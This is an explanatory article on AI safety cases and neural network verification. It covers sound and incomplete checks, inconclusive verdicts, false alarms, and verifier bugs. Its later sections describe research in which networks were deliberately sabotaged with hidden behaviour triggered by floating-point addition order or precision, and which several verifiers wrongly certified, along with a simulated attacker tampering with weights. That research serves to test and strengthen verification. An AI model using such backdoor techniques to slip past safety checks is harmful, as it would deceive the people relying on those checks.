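# What a safety case should claim when a sound but incomplete check fails

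## Safety cases and checks that can pass a system but not condemn it

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Companies that build or run nuclear plants, railways and aircraft write safety cases to convince a regulator or a customer, and researchers are now adapting the practice to AI models. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) says the demand for an explicit argument arose from disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988.

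Part of the evidence can come from automatic checks, which are programs that try to prove that a piece of software or a neural network can never do some particular bad thing. If a system passes, many of these checks guarantee that the bad thing cannot happen, but a system that fails may be faulty or may be fine and just hard to prove fine. After a failure, someone has to decide what the safety case may still claim.

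### Claim, argument and evidence

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), a standard for its contractors, ties every safety case to "a given application in a given environment", so a case cannot argue that a system is safe in general. Many engineers build the case from claims, arguments and evidence, using a notation that the British firm Adelard developed. In Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, a claim is a statement that readers can judge true or false, such as "Unit testing is complete". *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that evidence establishes facts that people can trust. The argument is the rule for getting from those facts to the claim.

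Suppose a shop wants to support the claim that a certain model of ladder will hold people who weigh up to 100 kg. The evidence is a record of a test in which one of these ladders held a 200 kg load. The argument linking the evidence to the claim is that a ladder that holds 200 kg will also hold 100 kg, and that the factory builds every ladder of this model alike.

The argument is the easiest part to forget, because the evidence can seem sufficient without it. A sceptic might accept the test record and still reject the conclusion, for example because the ladder has stood outdoors for ten winters. Safety engineers call such a reason for doubt a defeater. Holloway and Wasson (2021), in *A Primer on Argument Assessment*, insist that premises don't make an argument until somebody states why they should lead the audience to the conclusion. A safety case for an AI model has the same parts, though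 its claim is usually harder to support. Lee and colleagues give the example of claiming that a model cannot perform some harmful task, with test results as the evidence.

Heavner and Holloway (2017), in *Assurance Arguments for the Non-graphically-inclined*, write that the argument in a safety case should neither convince an assessor that an unsafe system is safe nor make the assessor doubt a safe one. An automatic check can be wrong in the same two ways. It is called sound if it never passes an unsafe system, and complete if it never rejects a safe one.

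### Soundness and completeness

A sound check never passes a system which violates the checked property. A complete check passes every system which satisfies it.

The ladder test is sound for the property "holds 100 kg", assuming the factory's ladders are alike, because any ladder that survives a 200 kg load can hold 100 kg. It is not complete, because a ladder that can carry only 150 kg breaks in the test even though it would have served every customer the shop had in mind. An engineer who sees a ladder break learns only that it could not carry 200 kg.

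For neural networks the property is usually a statement about a whole range of inputs. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, illustrate it with a network that reads handwritten digits. Take one picture of a 7 and let the brightness of every pixel shift by up to 0.05 in either direction. The property is that for every picture in this range the network's score for "7" stays higher than its score for any other digit. In the notation of Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, the check must establish that

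h(x) > 0 for every x in C,

where C is the set of allowed pictures and h(x) is the margin by which the correct digit beats its closest rival on picture x. There are far too many pictures in C for anyone to try them one by one, so the check has to reason about all of them together.

Let S be the set of systems that satisfy the property and P the set of systems that the check passes. The check is sound if P is a subset of S, and complete if S is a subset of P. A check that is both sound and complete passes exactly the systems that satisfy the property.

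Neither soundness nor completeness is useful alone, because a check that passes nothing is sound and one that passes everything is complete. A sound check becomes more useful as it passes more of S. Still, people who certify dangerous machinery insist on soundness and negotiate about completeness. In *Avionic Software Verification by Abstract Interpretation*, a talk on proving flight software free of runtime errors, Cousot (2007) stated "We always require Soundness!" and gave up completeness in the next line, because no automatic method that always finishes can settle such questions for every program.

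If a check is sound, any system that passes it satisfies the property, so any system that violates the property fails it. Failing the check shows that a system violates the property only if the check is also complete. The most common mistake is to infer a violation from a failure when the check is incomplete.

### Proved, refuted, inconclusive

A "fail" can mean either that a check found a fault or that it found nothing. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives a verifier, the program that does such checks, three possible answers: true, false and unknown. These are called proved, refuted and inconclusive below. A counterexample is a concrete input or run of the system that violates the property, such as an altered picture of a 7 that the network reads as a 1.

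| Verdict | What the check produced | What follows about the system |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | A proof that covers every allowed input | It satisfies the property, provided the check is sound |
| Refuted | A counterexample | It violates the property, provided the counterexample is real |
| Inconclusive | Neither | It may satisfy the property or violate it |

A check fails when it returns any verdict other than "proved", so a report of a failed check needs to state whether the property was refuted or the result was inconclusive. A false alarm is a failed check on a system that satisfies the property. A genuine counterexample shows that the system violates the property, so only inconclusive verdicts can be false alarms.

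The annual competition for neural network verifiers keeps the three verdicts separate. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that a tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, earned nothing for running out of time or returning "unknown", and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 properties and refuted 1,182 in the main track. The organisers checked refutations by running the network on each submitted input and looking at the output. Where two tools disagreed, the one that reported a violation had to produce a valid counterexample.

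One contributor to the competition ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 tasks drawn from six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per task, and 2,994 of them timed out, leaving the result inconclusive. The timeouts were very uneven. For one network, the tool proved that 60.28% of the test images keep their correct label under every allowed change, and it timed out on another 14.33%. The true share of such images is therefore between 60.28% and 74.61%. Someone who counts every timeout as a fault will report the lower bound as the true share.

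α,β-CROWN combines its fast approximate method with a search that splits hard problems into smaller ones, and the contributor describes the whole process as complete verification. The verifier PyRAT is complete for a common class of networks, but only in the sense that it always reaches true or false "given enough time", as its developers put it in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. With a deadline, a method that is complete in theory leaves some safe systems unproved.

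Even specialists confuse "not proved safe" with "proved unsafe". Boumazouza and colleagues write in their main text that when verification fails, at least one input violates the property. That is true of an exact verifier that runs to completion, but their method relies on approximate bounds, and their appendix allows for a "don't know" state in which the property holds but the verifier cannot prove it. A reader who relied only on the main-text claim when writing a safety case would record a fault that may not exist.

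### Searching for counterexamples instead

The other common way to examine a system is to search directly for inputs that make it fail, either by hand or with a program. For neural networks, the standard method is an adversarial attack, which alters an input in small steps, each chosen to shrink the margin h(x), until the network makes a mistake or the attack ends without finding one.

A search for counterexamples has the opposite strengths. A single violation shows that the property is false, and anyone can run the same input again to confirm it. Finding no violation doesn't prove that the property holds. Szász and colleagues point out that a search that returns "true" whenever it finds no counterexample is complete, because a system without counterexamples will never yield one. They add that the search has to run on the network as deployed. The method is not sound, because the search may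 have missed a counterexample.

Zhou and colleagues built a set of networks with counterexamples that the search is meant to miss. They trained each network to get chosen inputs wrong, but only by a small margin, because a large error would have been easier for an attack to find. A competing aim was to answer correctly on the altered inputs that attacks found during training. They then discarded every case in which a stronger attack still found a counterexample, which left 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples. In each remaining case, the attack finds no counterexample even though the property is certainly false.

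These cases test the verifiers, because any "proved" verdict on one of them must be a mistake. They exposed such mistakes in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, all well-established tools. A method can be sound on paper while the program that implements it has bugs, so an assessor who reads "proved" is trusting both the method and the program.

In practice, tools combine the two approaches. NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, first samples inputs in search of a counterexample. If it finds none, it attempts a proof with a rough approximation, then with finer ones, until it succeeds or runs out of time. The search can produce a refuted verdict and the proof attempt a proved one, so an inconclusive verdict from such a tool means that neither succeeded.

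### Two meanings of "false positive"

Some writers say that sound tools produce false positives, and others say that soundness means having none. Both are correct, because the two groups count different things as a positive.

In static analysis, which examines program code automatically without running it, the positive is an alarm. *Differentially Testing Soundness and Precision of Program Analyzers* (2018) says that a sound analysis may generate false positives, meaning spurious warnings. Boumazouza and colleagues instead count a certificate as the positive, so they describe soundness as "No False Positives" and completeness as "No False Negatives". If a sound tool warns of a division by zero that can never occur, the warning is a false positive under the first convention and a false negative under the second, because the tool did not certify a true property. *New Opportunities for Integrated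 Formal Methods* (2018) uses both conventions. It treats false-positive error findings as a problem, but it also matches soundness to perfect precision, which means no false positives.

"Sound" and "complete" can also swap meanings. *Engineering a Formally Verified Automated Bug Finder* (2023) calls a tool sound if every bug it reports is real, and complete if it eventually reports every bug. "False alarm" also has a looser use. *How to Find Actionable Static Analysis Warnings* (2022) notes that some researchers apply it to any warning that developers do not act on, including warnings about real faults.

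From here on, "false alarm" always means a failed check on a system that satisfies the property, even where a source uses another term. When a tool checks many properties of one program, each alarm is a failed check on one of them. "Sound" and "complete" apply only to checks meant to prove a property, not to bug finders.

### Two gaps, and what people do about a failed check

A sound but incomplete check leaves two gaps in a safety case. The first is that the check rejects some safe systems, like the ladder that could carry 150 kg. Cousot reported that automatic proofs fail in 5 to 15% of cases. Cousot also noted that even 1% would be too many on a large program, since 1% of 500,000 potential alarms is 5,000, too many to work through by hand.

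The second gap is that a system can pass the check and still be unsafe in ways the check does not cover. The load test shows that the ladder will not break under a customer, but not that its feet will grip a wet floor. A proof about one picture of a 7 covers small changes in brightness to that picture, but not rotations of it or any other picture. A safety case that concludes "the system is safe" from "the check passed" needs a further argument for everything outside the checked property.

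When the verdict is "refuted", the property as written is false and the safety case cannot claim it. The Ministry of Defence calls such material counter-evidence, which it defines as evidence with the potential to refute a safety claim. It is much less clear whether an inconclusive verdict also counts as counter-evidence, and people respond to it in different ways.

Some would block the system, because they place the burden of proof on whoever claims it is safe. This is the reverse of the competition's rule for settling disagreements between tools. An inconclusive verdict leaves the safety claim unsupported, so the system stays out of use until somebody fixes it or proves it safe.

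Others treat the failed check as just one tool among several and would instead support the claim with testing, manual code inspection or a record of trouble-free operation.

A third response is to quantify the doubt. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) judge confidence in a safety case from four perspectives: probabilistic assessment, logical soundness, exposure to counter-arguments and remaining risks. After a failed check, probabilistic assessment means estimating how much more likely a real fault has become. This depends on how often the check fails systems that have no fault.

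## Why a sound check rejects safe systems

How often a check rejects safe systems depends largely on how it handles many inputs at once. A verifier computes a set guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce, then tests whether every output in the set is acceptable. This is called over-approximation, because the set usually also contains outputs the network can never produce. If even one of these extra outputs is unacceptable, a safe system fails the check.

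A sound check rejects some safe systems because it discards information to keep its work manageable. *Static Analysis and Verification of Aerospace Software by Abstract Interpretation* (Bertrane, Cousot and colleagues) gives an example. Suppose an analyser records which states a program can reach, but not in what order, and an engineer asks whether state A always comes before state B. If the program can reach both, the analyser has to return "I don't know", even if A does always come first.

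### A network with two hidden units

The same thing happens in a network small enough to work through by hand. It has one input x, which lies between -1 and 1, and two hidden units, which are intermediate values on the way to the output:

a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(-x).

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves all others unchanged. The output is y = a + b, where a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(-x). If x is positive, a equals x and b is zero. If x is negative, a is zero and b equals -x. Either way, y is the absolute value of x, and since x lies between -1 and 1, y lies between 0 and 1.

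Suppose safety requires an output of at most 1.5. The network satisfies this with room to spare. Interval arithmetic, the simplest sound method, tries to prove it by tracking only the smallest and largest value that each quantity can take:

1. x lies in [-1, 1], and so does -x.
2. ReLU cuts off the negative part, so a lies in [0, 1] and b lies in [0, 1].
3. Adding the lower ends and the upper ends puts y in [0, 2].

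The upper end, 2, is above 1.5, so the verdict is inconclusive. The third step loses precision because interval arithmetic does not track that a and b depend on the same x. The unit a reaches 1 only when x = 1, and b reaches 1 only when x = -1, so no single input makes both reach 1.

Let M be the largest output the network can produce and B the upper bound that the method computes. A sound method never gives a B smaller than M. *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any method that enlarges the set of possible behaviours, since the maximum over a larger set cannot be smaller. The property "output at most t" is true whenever t is at least M, but the method proves it only when t is at least B. It therefore raises a false alarm for every limit t from M up to just below B. In the example, M is 1 and B is 2, so interval arithmetic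 raises a false alarm for a limit of 1.5.

If the requirement is instead "output at most 0.9", it is false, because x = 1 gives an output of 1. Interval arithmetic still computes a bound of 2, so someone who sees only the bound cannot tell the false requirement from the true one. To refute the false requirement, a tool has to find an input that violates it, such as x = 1.

### Tightening the bound

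An engineer who gets an inconclusive verdict can try refinement, which repeats the check with a tighter approximation or on smaller pieces of the input space. Here it is enough to split the input range at 0. If x lies in [0, 1], then -x is never positive, so b is exactly 0 and y lies in [0, 1]. If x lies in [-1, 0], then a is exactly 0 and y again lies in [0, 1]. The two pieces cover every input, and y never exceeds 1.5 on either, which proves the property.

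Where the engineer cuts matters. If the engineer had cut at 0.6, the piece from -1 to 0.6 would have allowed a to reach 0.6 and b to reach 1, and the bound of 1.6 would still have been too high. Verifiers therefore estimate how much each possible cut would help before making one.

Splitting can also expose a real violation. On the piece from 0.95 to 1, interval arithmetic puts the output between 0.95 and 1. The lower bound is above 0.9, so every input in that piece is a counterexample to "output at most 0.9".

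A different remedy is to remember how each unit depends on x. Kwiatkowska and Zhang, in *When to Trust AI*, describe the usual way of doing this, called linear relaxation. If the number z that enters a unit can range from a negative value l to a positive value u, then

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z - l)/(u - l).

The right-hand side is the straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU curve. In the worked network, l is -1 and u is 1, so a is at most (x + 1)/2 and b is at most (1 - x)/2. Adding the two bounds cancels x and leaves 1, which proves "output at most 1.5" without splitting.

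The bound is rarely this tight. Kwiatkowska and Zhang work through a slightly larger network, with two inputs and two hidden layers, whose first output never exceeds 6. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 8 for that output, and their linear relaxation gives 7, so neither method could prove that it stays below 6.5, even though it does. The loose upper bound doesn't affect the property they want to prove, that the first output is never smaller than the second, because that proof needs only a lower bound on the first output and an upper bound on the second, and both are 0.

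All of the error in a linear relaxation comes from units whose input can be either positive or negative. A unit whose input always has the same sign either outputs zero or passes its input through, so it needs no approximation. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen used this to make harder test cases for the annual verification competition. Their tool, Relusplitter, rewrites a network so that it computes the same outputs but has more units whose input can take either sign. This makes the property harder to prove without changing whether it is true, so two networks that behave identically can get different verdicts depending on how they are written. In the 2025 results that Kaulen and colleagues report, the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, left 22% of the cases in this benchmark undecided.

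### Why better engineering does not close the gap

Sometimes no choice of lines lets the linear method prove a true property. A small change to the worked network gives an example. If both hidden units, a and b, compute ReLU(x) and the output is a - b, the two units are always equal, so the output is always 0 and "output at most 0.4" is true.

Any method that approximates each unit separately allows some region of (input, output) pairs for each unit. For the method to be sound, this region must contain the whole ReLU curve, including the points (-1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1). If the region is also convex, it contains the straight line between any two of its points, so it contains (0, 0.5), the midpoint between (-1, 0) and (1, 1). At x = 0 the method must therefore allow a = 0.5 together with b = 0, which makes the output 0.5. It cannot prove the property, even with better-tuned lines or a faster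 computer.

This limit applies to methods that relax each unit separately into a convex region and do not split. Splitting at 0 avoids the limit, as does approximating the two units jointly, but both take more computing time. With splitting, the time can grow exponentially with the number of units, because each unit is either on or off and a network with n units has up to 2ⁿ combinations. ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, has 300 units per network, which allows about 10⁹⁰ combinations.

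Verifiers avoid most of this work because many combinations never occur and a good bound can rule out huge numbers of them at once. The first attempts to verify the ACAS Xu networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN settled all 186 properties, proving 139 and refuting 47, with a limit of about two minutes for each. So engineering can greatly shrink the gap on a given kind of network.

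Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that can quickly decide for every network whether one exists, and most computer scientists believe there is no such method.

Verifying ReLU networks is hard because they can encode a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The solver has to set each variable to true or false so that every clause in a list holds, where a clause looks like "p or q or not r". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a hidden unit that computes ReLU(r - p - q) outputs 1 if this clause fails and 0 if it holds. Further units can catch inputs that are neither true nor false, because x - ReLU(2x - 1) is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. If a verifier has to prove that no valid input satisfies every clause, a counterexample is exactly a solution to the puzzle. A verifier that was fast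 on all ReLU networks would therefore be fast on all 3-SAT puzzles. Verification is also no harder than the other problems in 3-SAT's class, because anyone who knows which units are on at a counterexample can treat the network as linear and recover the counterexample quickly with standard methods.

Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built 100 competition cases from such puzzles, 50 with true properties and 50 with false ones. He chose puzzles whose answers were already known, so anyone can count the false alarms. In 2025 α,β-CROWN decided all 100 cases correctly. PyRAT found all 50 counterexamples but proved only 9 of the 50 true properties. The other 41 were false alarms, presumably because PyRAT ran out of time, since it is complete for these networks only without a deadline.

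The limit is stricter for ordinary programs, which can have infinitely many states. Bertrane and colleagues note that an analyser that is sound and always finishes must be inconclusive on infinitely many programs, unless it deals only with finite models. It will also succeed on infinitely many, they add, and the designer's art is to make these the programs its users care about. A ReLU network has only finitely many on-off combinations, so a complete check exists in principle and the obstacle is time.

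Gokavarapu and colleagues conclude that developers can either restrict themselves to networks that are easy to certify or accept that some cases will stay undecided. Many teams combine the two by training a network to have tight bounds, which usually makes it somewhat less accurate, and accepting the cases that remain undecided.

### Measuring the undecided share

A team that doesn't know which undecided cases are safe can't count the false alarms, but it can bound them. Suppose the team checks N cases, such as test images, and gets P proofs, R genuine counterexamples and U undecided cases. The share of cases that satisfy the property is at least P/N, often called certified accuracy when the cases are images, and at most 1 - R/N, the share for which no attack or verifier has found a counterexample. These bounds differ by U/N, the unresolved share. The number of false alarms is between 0 and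 U.

In the main track of the 2026 competition, the winner, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of 3,373 cases, according to Ladner and colleagues, leaving 209 (about 6%) undecided. Comparing it with SuperSimple, a deliberately plain tool entered by Konstantin Kaulen, gives some idea of how much refinement contributes. SuperSimple searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% of α,β-CROWN's total, but only 544 proofs, or 27%. The lack of splitting does not explain the whole gap, because SuperSimple has results on only 17 benchmarks and α,β-CROWN has results on 24. Even so, SuperSimple fell much further behind on proofs than on counterexamples, and missing proofs cause false alarms.

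The people who propose the benchmarks choose many of the cases for their difficulty, so the 6% does not estimate how often a verifier will be stuck on a new system. One 2025 benchmark used vision transformers, a more complicated type of image network. Its designers threw out every image for which a strong attack found a counterexample and every image that a basic method could easily verify. Of the 200 cases they kept, α,β-CROWN proved 125 and refuted none. The 75 undecided cases are 37.5% of the benchmark, but a far smaller share of the images the designers started with.

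Full test sets give fairer results. The run of 60,000 tasks used six image classifiers, in three pairs of a standard network and a wider one. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet contains somewhat larger ones in 200 classes. The fraction beside each name is the largest change allowed to any pixel value, where pixel values range from 0 to 1.

| Images and allowed change | Network | Proved | Undecided | Share that satisfies the property |
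|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04% to 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28% to 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49% to 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60% to 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81% to 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35% to 32.36% |

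In the first pair, the standard network's proved share is almost six percentage points higher, but the wide network has the higher upper limit and may be more robust. A buyer who compared only the proved shares would choose the standard network and might get the less robust one. The ranges overlap in all three pairs, so these results don't show which network in each pair keeps its correct answers on more of the images.

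The unresolved share also tends to grow with the size of the network. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on three networks that read handwritten digits, with two, four and six layers of 256 units. When each pixel could change by up to 0.03, the verifier timed out on 0.4% of the images for the smallest network, 7% for the middle one and 15% for the largest. With changes of up to 0.05, the figures were 2%, 20% and 28%. Accumulating errors would explain this growth, since each layer's bounds are computed from the already loose bounds of the layer before. The deeper networks also have more units to split.

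### When the property is stricter than the hazard

A check can also reject a safe system because the property is stricter than safety requires. Suppose the output of the network in the worked example becomes dangerous only above 1.2, but an engineer wrote "at most 0.9" to leave a margin. The input x = 1 violates the written property, so the verifier correctly reports a violation even though the system is safe.

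An input range that is too wide has the same effect. If the sensor that supplies x only gives readings between -0.8 and 0.8, the output never goes above 0.8 and the counterexample x = 1 never occurs. But there can be good reasons to use a wide range. Bertrane and colleagues give the example of letting a voltage take any value that its hardware register can hold. They argue that well-designed software should be ready for any reading, because sensors fail.

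These refutations are correct about the property as written, so tighter bounds will not remove them. They are false alarms only about the looser property that the safety case needs, so someone has to look at the counterexample and decide whether it matters.

Afzal and colleagues tried to find out how often this happens in image recognition. The standard property requires that a small change to an image never changes the network's answer, but some images are ambiguous. In one case, the verifier altered a handwritten 0 until the network read it as a 6. The altered image also looks like a 6 to a person, so a domain expert would hardly call the network's answer a fault.

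Experts cannot inspect thousands of counterexamples, so the researchers used a group of other classifiers instead, nine for digits and thirteen for CIFAR-10 photographs. They considered a label reasonable if roughly 30% of the group chose it for the altered image, and they counted a counterexample as a false alarm if the network's label was reasonable. Across all the networks they tested, 190 of 3,320 digit counterexamples (5.7%) and 75 of 2,231 photograph counterexamples (3.4%) were false alarms. The paper's headline rates of 6.9% and 1.95% match only one network from each set.

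The stand-in group was poor at identifying ambiguity. The researchers reviewed the 695 counterexamples for one digit network by hand and reached a different verdict from the group's on 57 of them. They judged 79 to be false alarms, or 11.4%, although the paper prints 12.86%. The group had identified only 35 of those 79. For one photograph network, the researchers counted 35 false alarms, of which the group had identified 8. The automatic count was too low on both networks.

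They then loosened the property itself to allow any answer that the group considers reasonable for the original image. When they inspected the new counterexamples for the same digit network by hand, the false alarm rate had dropped to 3.2%.

Loosening the property only raised the number of images with a proof from 294 to 307. For many of the others, the verifier found a worse counterexample. One picture of a 7 had an altered version that the network classified as a 1, which was excusable because the group thought the original could be either digit. When the property allowed both answers, the verifier found another altered version that the network classified as an 8. An engineer who dismisses a counterexample as harmless therefore has to rerun the check with the looser property before claiming that the network is safe on that input.

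## What a passed check leaves untested

A system that passes a sound check can still do harm. The checking tool may have a bug, or the software in use may differ from the model that the tool analysed. The property that the engineers chose to check may also not cover the harm.

### When the tool is wrong

Researchers need problems with known answers to measure how often verifiers are wrong. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) presents NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a collection of 912 such problems. Each is a C program containing neural network code, from a single mathematical function to a whole network, together with a property of its output. The property holds in 450 of the programs and fails in 462. The researchers found the answer for many of the smallest programs by trying every possible 32-bit input.

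Eight general-purpose verifiers for C code produced 7,296 results on the collection, with a limit of 900 seconds of processor time per program. Of these, 86% were inconclusive, 11% correct and 3% wrong.

| Tool | Correct | Wrong "safe" | Wrong "unsafe" | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 0 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 0 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 0 | 853 |
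| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 0 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

Four tools made no mistakes, but three of them decided fewer than 40 programs each. CBMC decided the most programs, and about a quarter of its decisions were wrong.

All of CBMC's mistakes were false alarms. Most seem to occur because CBMC often lets functions such as the exponential return almost any number. CBMC prints a counterexample with each "unsafe" verdict. When the researchers ran the programs on some of the counterexamples from false alarms, the property held.

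PeSCo made the more dangerous mistake of returning "safe" for programs that violate their property. Ten of its 34 "safe" verdicts (29%) were wrong.

A wrong "safe" is worse than "unknown" because it gives nobody a reason to look further. After an "unknown", engineers know the claim still needs support and can test the system or try another tool. A wrong "safe" puts false evidence into the safety case, comes with no counterexample to rerun, and may lead the team to skip the tests that would have found the fault. The neural network verification competition penalises wrong answers so heavily that guessing raises a tool's score on average only if the guesses are right more than about 94% of the time.

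A tool's record can also change sharply between versions. Manino and colleagues, who all work on ESBMC, ran its older releases on the same programs. Between the 2021 and 2022 versions, correct proofs rose from 119 to 350, which would have looked like great progress to anyone who didn't know the right answers, but wrong proofs also rose, from 34 to 234. A faulty implementation of k-induction, a technique for proving properties of loops, caused the increase in wrong proofs, and the developers did not discover the fault until the first version of the benchmark came out. The 2024 version gave no wrong proofs, the 2025 version ten, and the 2026 version none.

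Verifiers built for neural networks decide far more cases, but they have bugs too. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues recorded incorrect results or missing counterexamples for 8 of the 13 tools. The counts ranged from 955 for Agate, an early prototype, to one for the winner, α,β-CROWN. These counts don't show how many proofs were wrong, because they also include claimed violations without a valid counterexample.

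Zhou and colleagues built networks with planted counterexamples, which isolate wrong proofs and led to the cause of one bug. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both "proved" false properties of networks with an average-pooling layer, which slides a small window across the data and outputs the average at each position. Both tools rely on a library called auto_LiRPA, whose code was written only for windows that move by exactly their own width. The windows in the affected networks moved by a different amount, and the library computed wrong bounds without warning. Its developers have since fixed the bug.

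On one network with nine planted counterexamples, both tools wrongly proved all nine properties when they used the same splitting strategy. A safety case that cited their agreement as independent confirmation would have counted one mistake twice. The 2023 version of a third tool, Marabou, wrongly proved 29 of 30 properties across three other networks. Its developers suspected a problem in how Marabou worked with an outside solver, but they did not know the exact cause.

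Benchmarks can also use properties that are known to be true. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) generated such cases in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* and found an implementation bug and several problems with numerical tolerances in popular verifiers.

A more thorough remedy is for the verifier to output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. A bug in the verifier then does no harm if the checker is correct. Ladner and colleagues list mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition, so for now most users have to trust the verifier itself.

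### When the deployed system differs from the checked one

Neural network verifiers usually analyse a network that calculates with exact real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of binary digits, so they round the result of most operations. This can make a true property false. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, a function used inside some networks:

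SoftSign(x) = x/(1 + |x|).

In exact arithmetic, SoftSign never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, x = 15 gives 0.9375, but the slightly larger input 15.00000286 gives 0.93749994. A correct proof that the formula never decreases would therefore not hold for the program.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used such errors to show that two verifiers were unsound. Szász and colleagues took the problem further by looking at the order in which a computer adds numbers. The common 64-bit format keeps 53 binary digits, so it cannot store 2⁵³ + 1 and can round it to 2⁵³. The order then changes the answer:

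- 2⁵³ + 1 - 2⁵³ gives 0, because the 1 disappears in the first addition.
- 2⁵³ - 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

Users of a network rarely control this order. It depends on the processor, the software library and how many images the network processes at once. On parallel hardware, it can also change from run to run.

Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact output of the network, and practically sound if they contain every output that the deployed network can produce. They prove that theoretical soundness does not guarantee practical soundness. Interval arithmetic that follows one order of addition can miss a result that another order produces. Using exact arithmetic in the verifier does not help, because the bounds would still be for the exact network rather than the deployed one.

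To show that the gap can matter, they sabotaged a network that reads handwritten digits. They added neurons that detect how the computer does arithmetic and switch on a hidden behaviour under chosen conditions. The hardest detector to catch adds 512 ones, adds a huge number such as 2⁵³, and then subtracts that number. In that order the result is 512 and the network works normally. If the huge number comes first, rounding removes every 1, the result is 0, and the network gives wrong answers. The sabotaged networks read 98.11% of test images correctly when the hidden behaviour is off and 0.11% when it is on.

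The researchers made five such networks. Two react to the precision of the arithmetic, one to 32-bit and one to 64-bit. The other three, Order1 to Order3, react to the order of addition. The researchers ran these three in eight environments, combining two software libraries, two kinds of processor and two batch sizes. They also tested eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on the networks, using the first 100 test images. A verifier caught the sabotage if it certified none of the images.

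| Network | Environments where the hidden behaviour appeared | Verifier configurations misled |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Wherever the precision matched the trigger | 10 of 10 |
| Order1 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order2 | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order3 | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

A small difference in deployment can determine whether Order1 fails. Running in PyTorch on a graphics processor, it failed when it read images one at a time but worked normally when it read them ten at a time.

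MIPVerify, MN-BaB, GCP-CROWN and all three configurations of β-CROWN, a method that α,β-CROWN builds on, failed to detect Order2. DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono detected it. The researchers attribute these detections to luck, since the four methods don't guarantee that their bounds cover every order.

Order3 is weaker evidence, because the failure the verifiers missed is possible in principle but never occurred in any environment tested. Szász and colleagues reply that listing every order a real environment might use is very hard, so a practically sound verifier has to account for all of them.

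They do not offer a verifier that meets this standard, and they expect any practical one to need strong assumptions about the deployment environment. If the environment always adds numbers in the same order, a verifier can restore the guarantee by using that order with the same precision and rounding rules.

All of these networks were sabotaged, so they don't show how often rounding undermines a proof about an ordinary one. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested both kinds. The method behind these tests uses the margin m by which the winning label beats a rival and a number L that limits how fast the margin can shrink as the input changes. The label is safe against all changes up to size ε if

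m > Lε

for every rival label. Murray used a certifier whose code had itself been formally verified and which calculates exactly. For three normally trained image networks, a search found no false certificates for test images at the standard values of ε. False certificates did exist elsewhere, but only for changes of about two millionths or less.

Murray then simulated an attacker who edits the network, adding a million to every value in the last hidden layer and removing its effect in the output layer. The two edits almost cancel in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic the huge values cause large rounding errors. The edited digit network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the certifier passed 9,549 of the 10,000 images. The search found counterexamples for 24 of those, and for 204 and 370 on the other two networks, though it may have missed more. For networks like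 these, rounding is therefore a minor concern when the weights come from a trusted source, but it becomes serious if somebody could have tampered with them.

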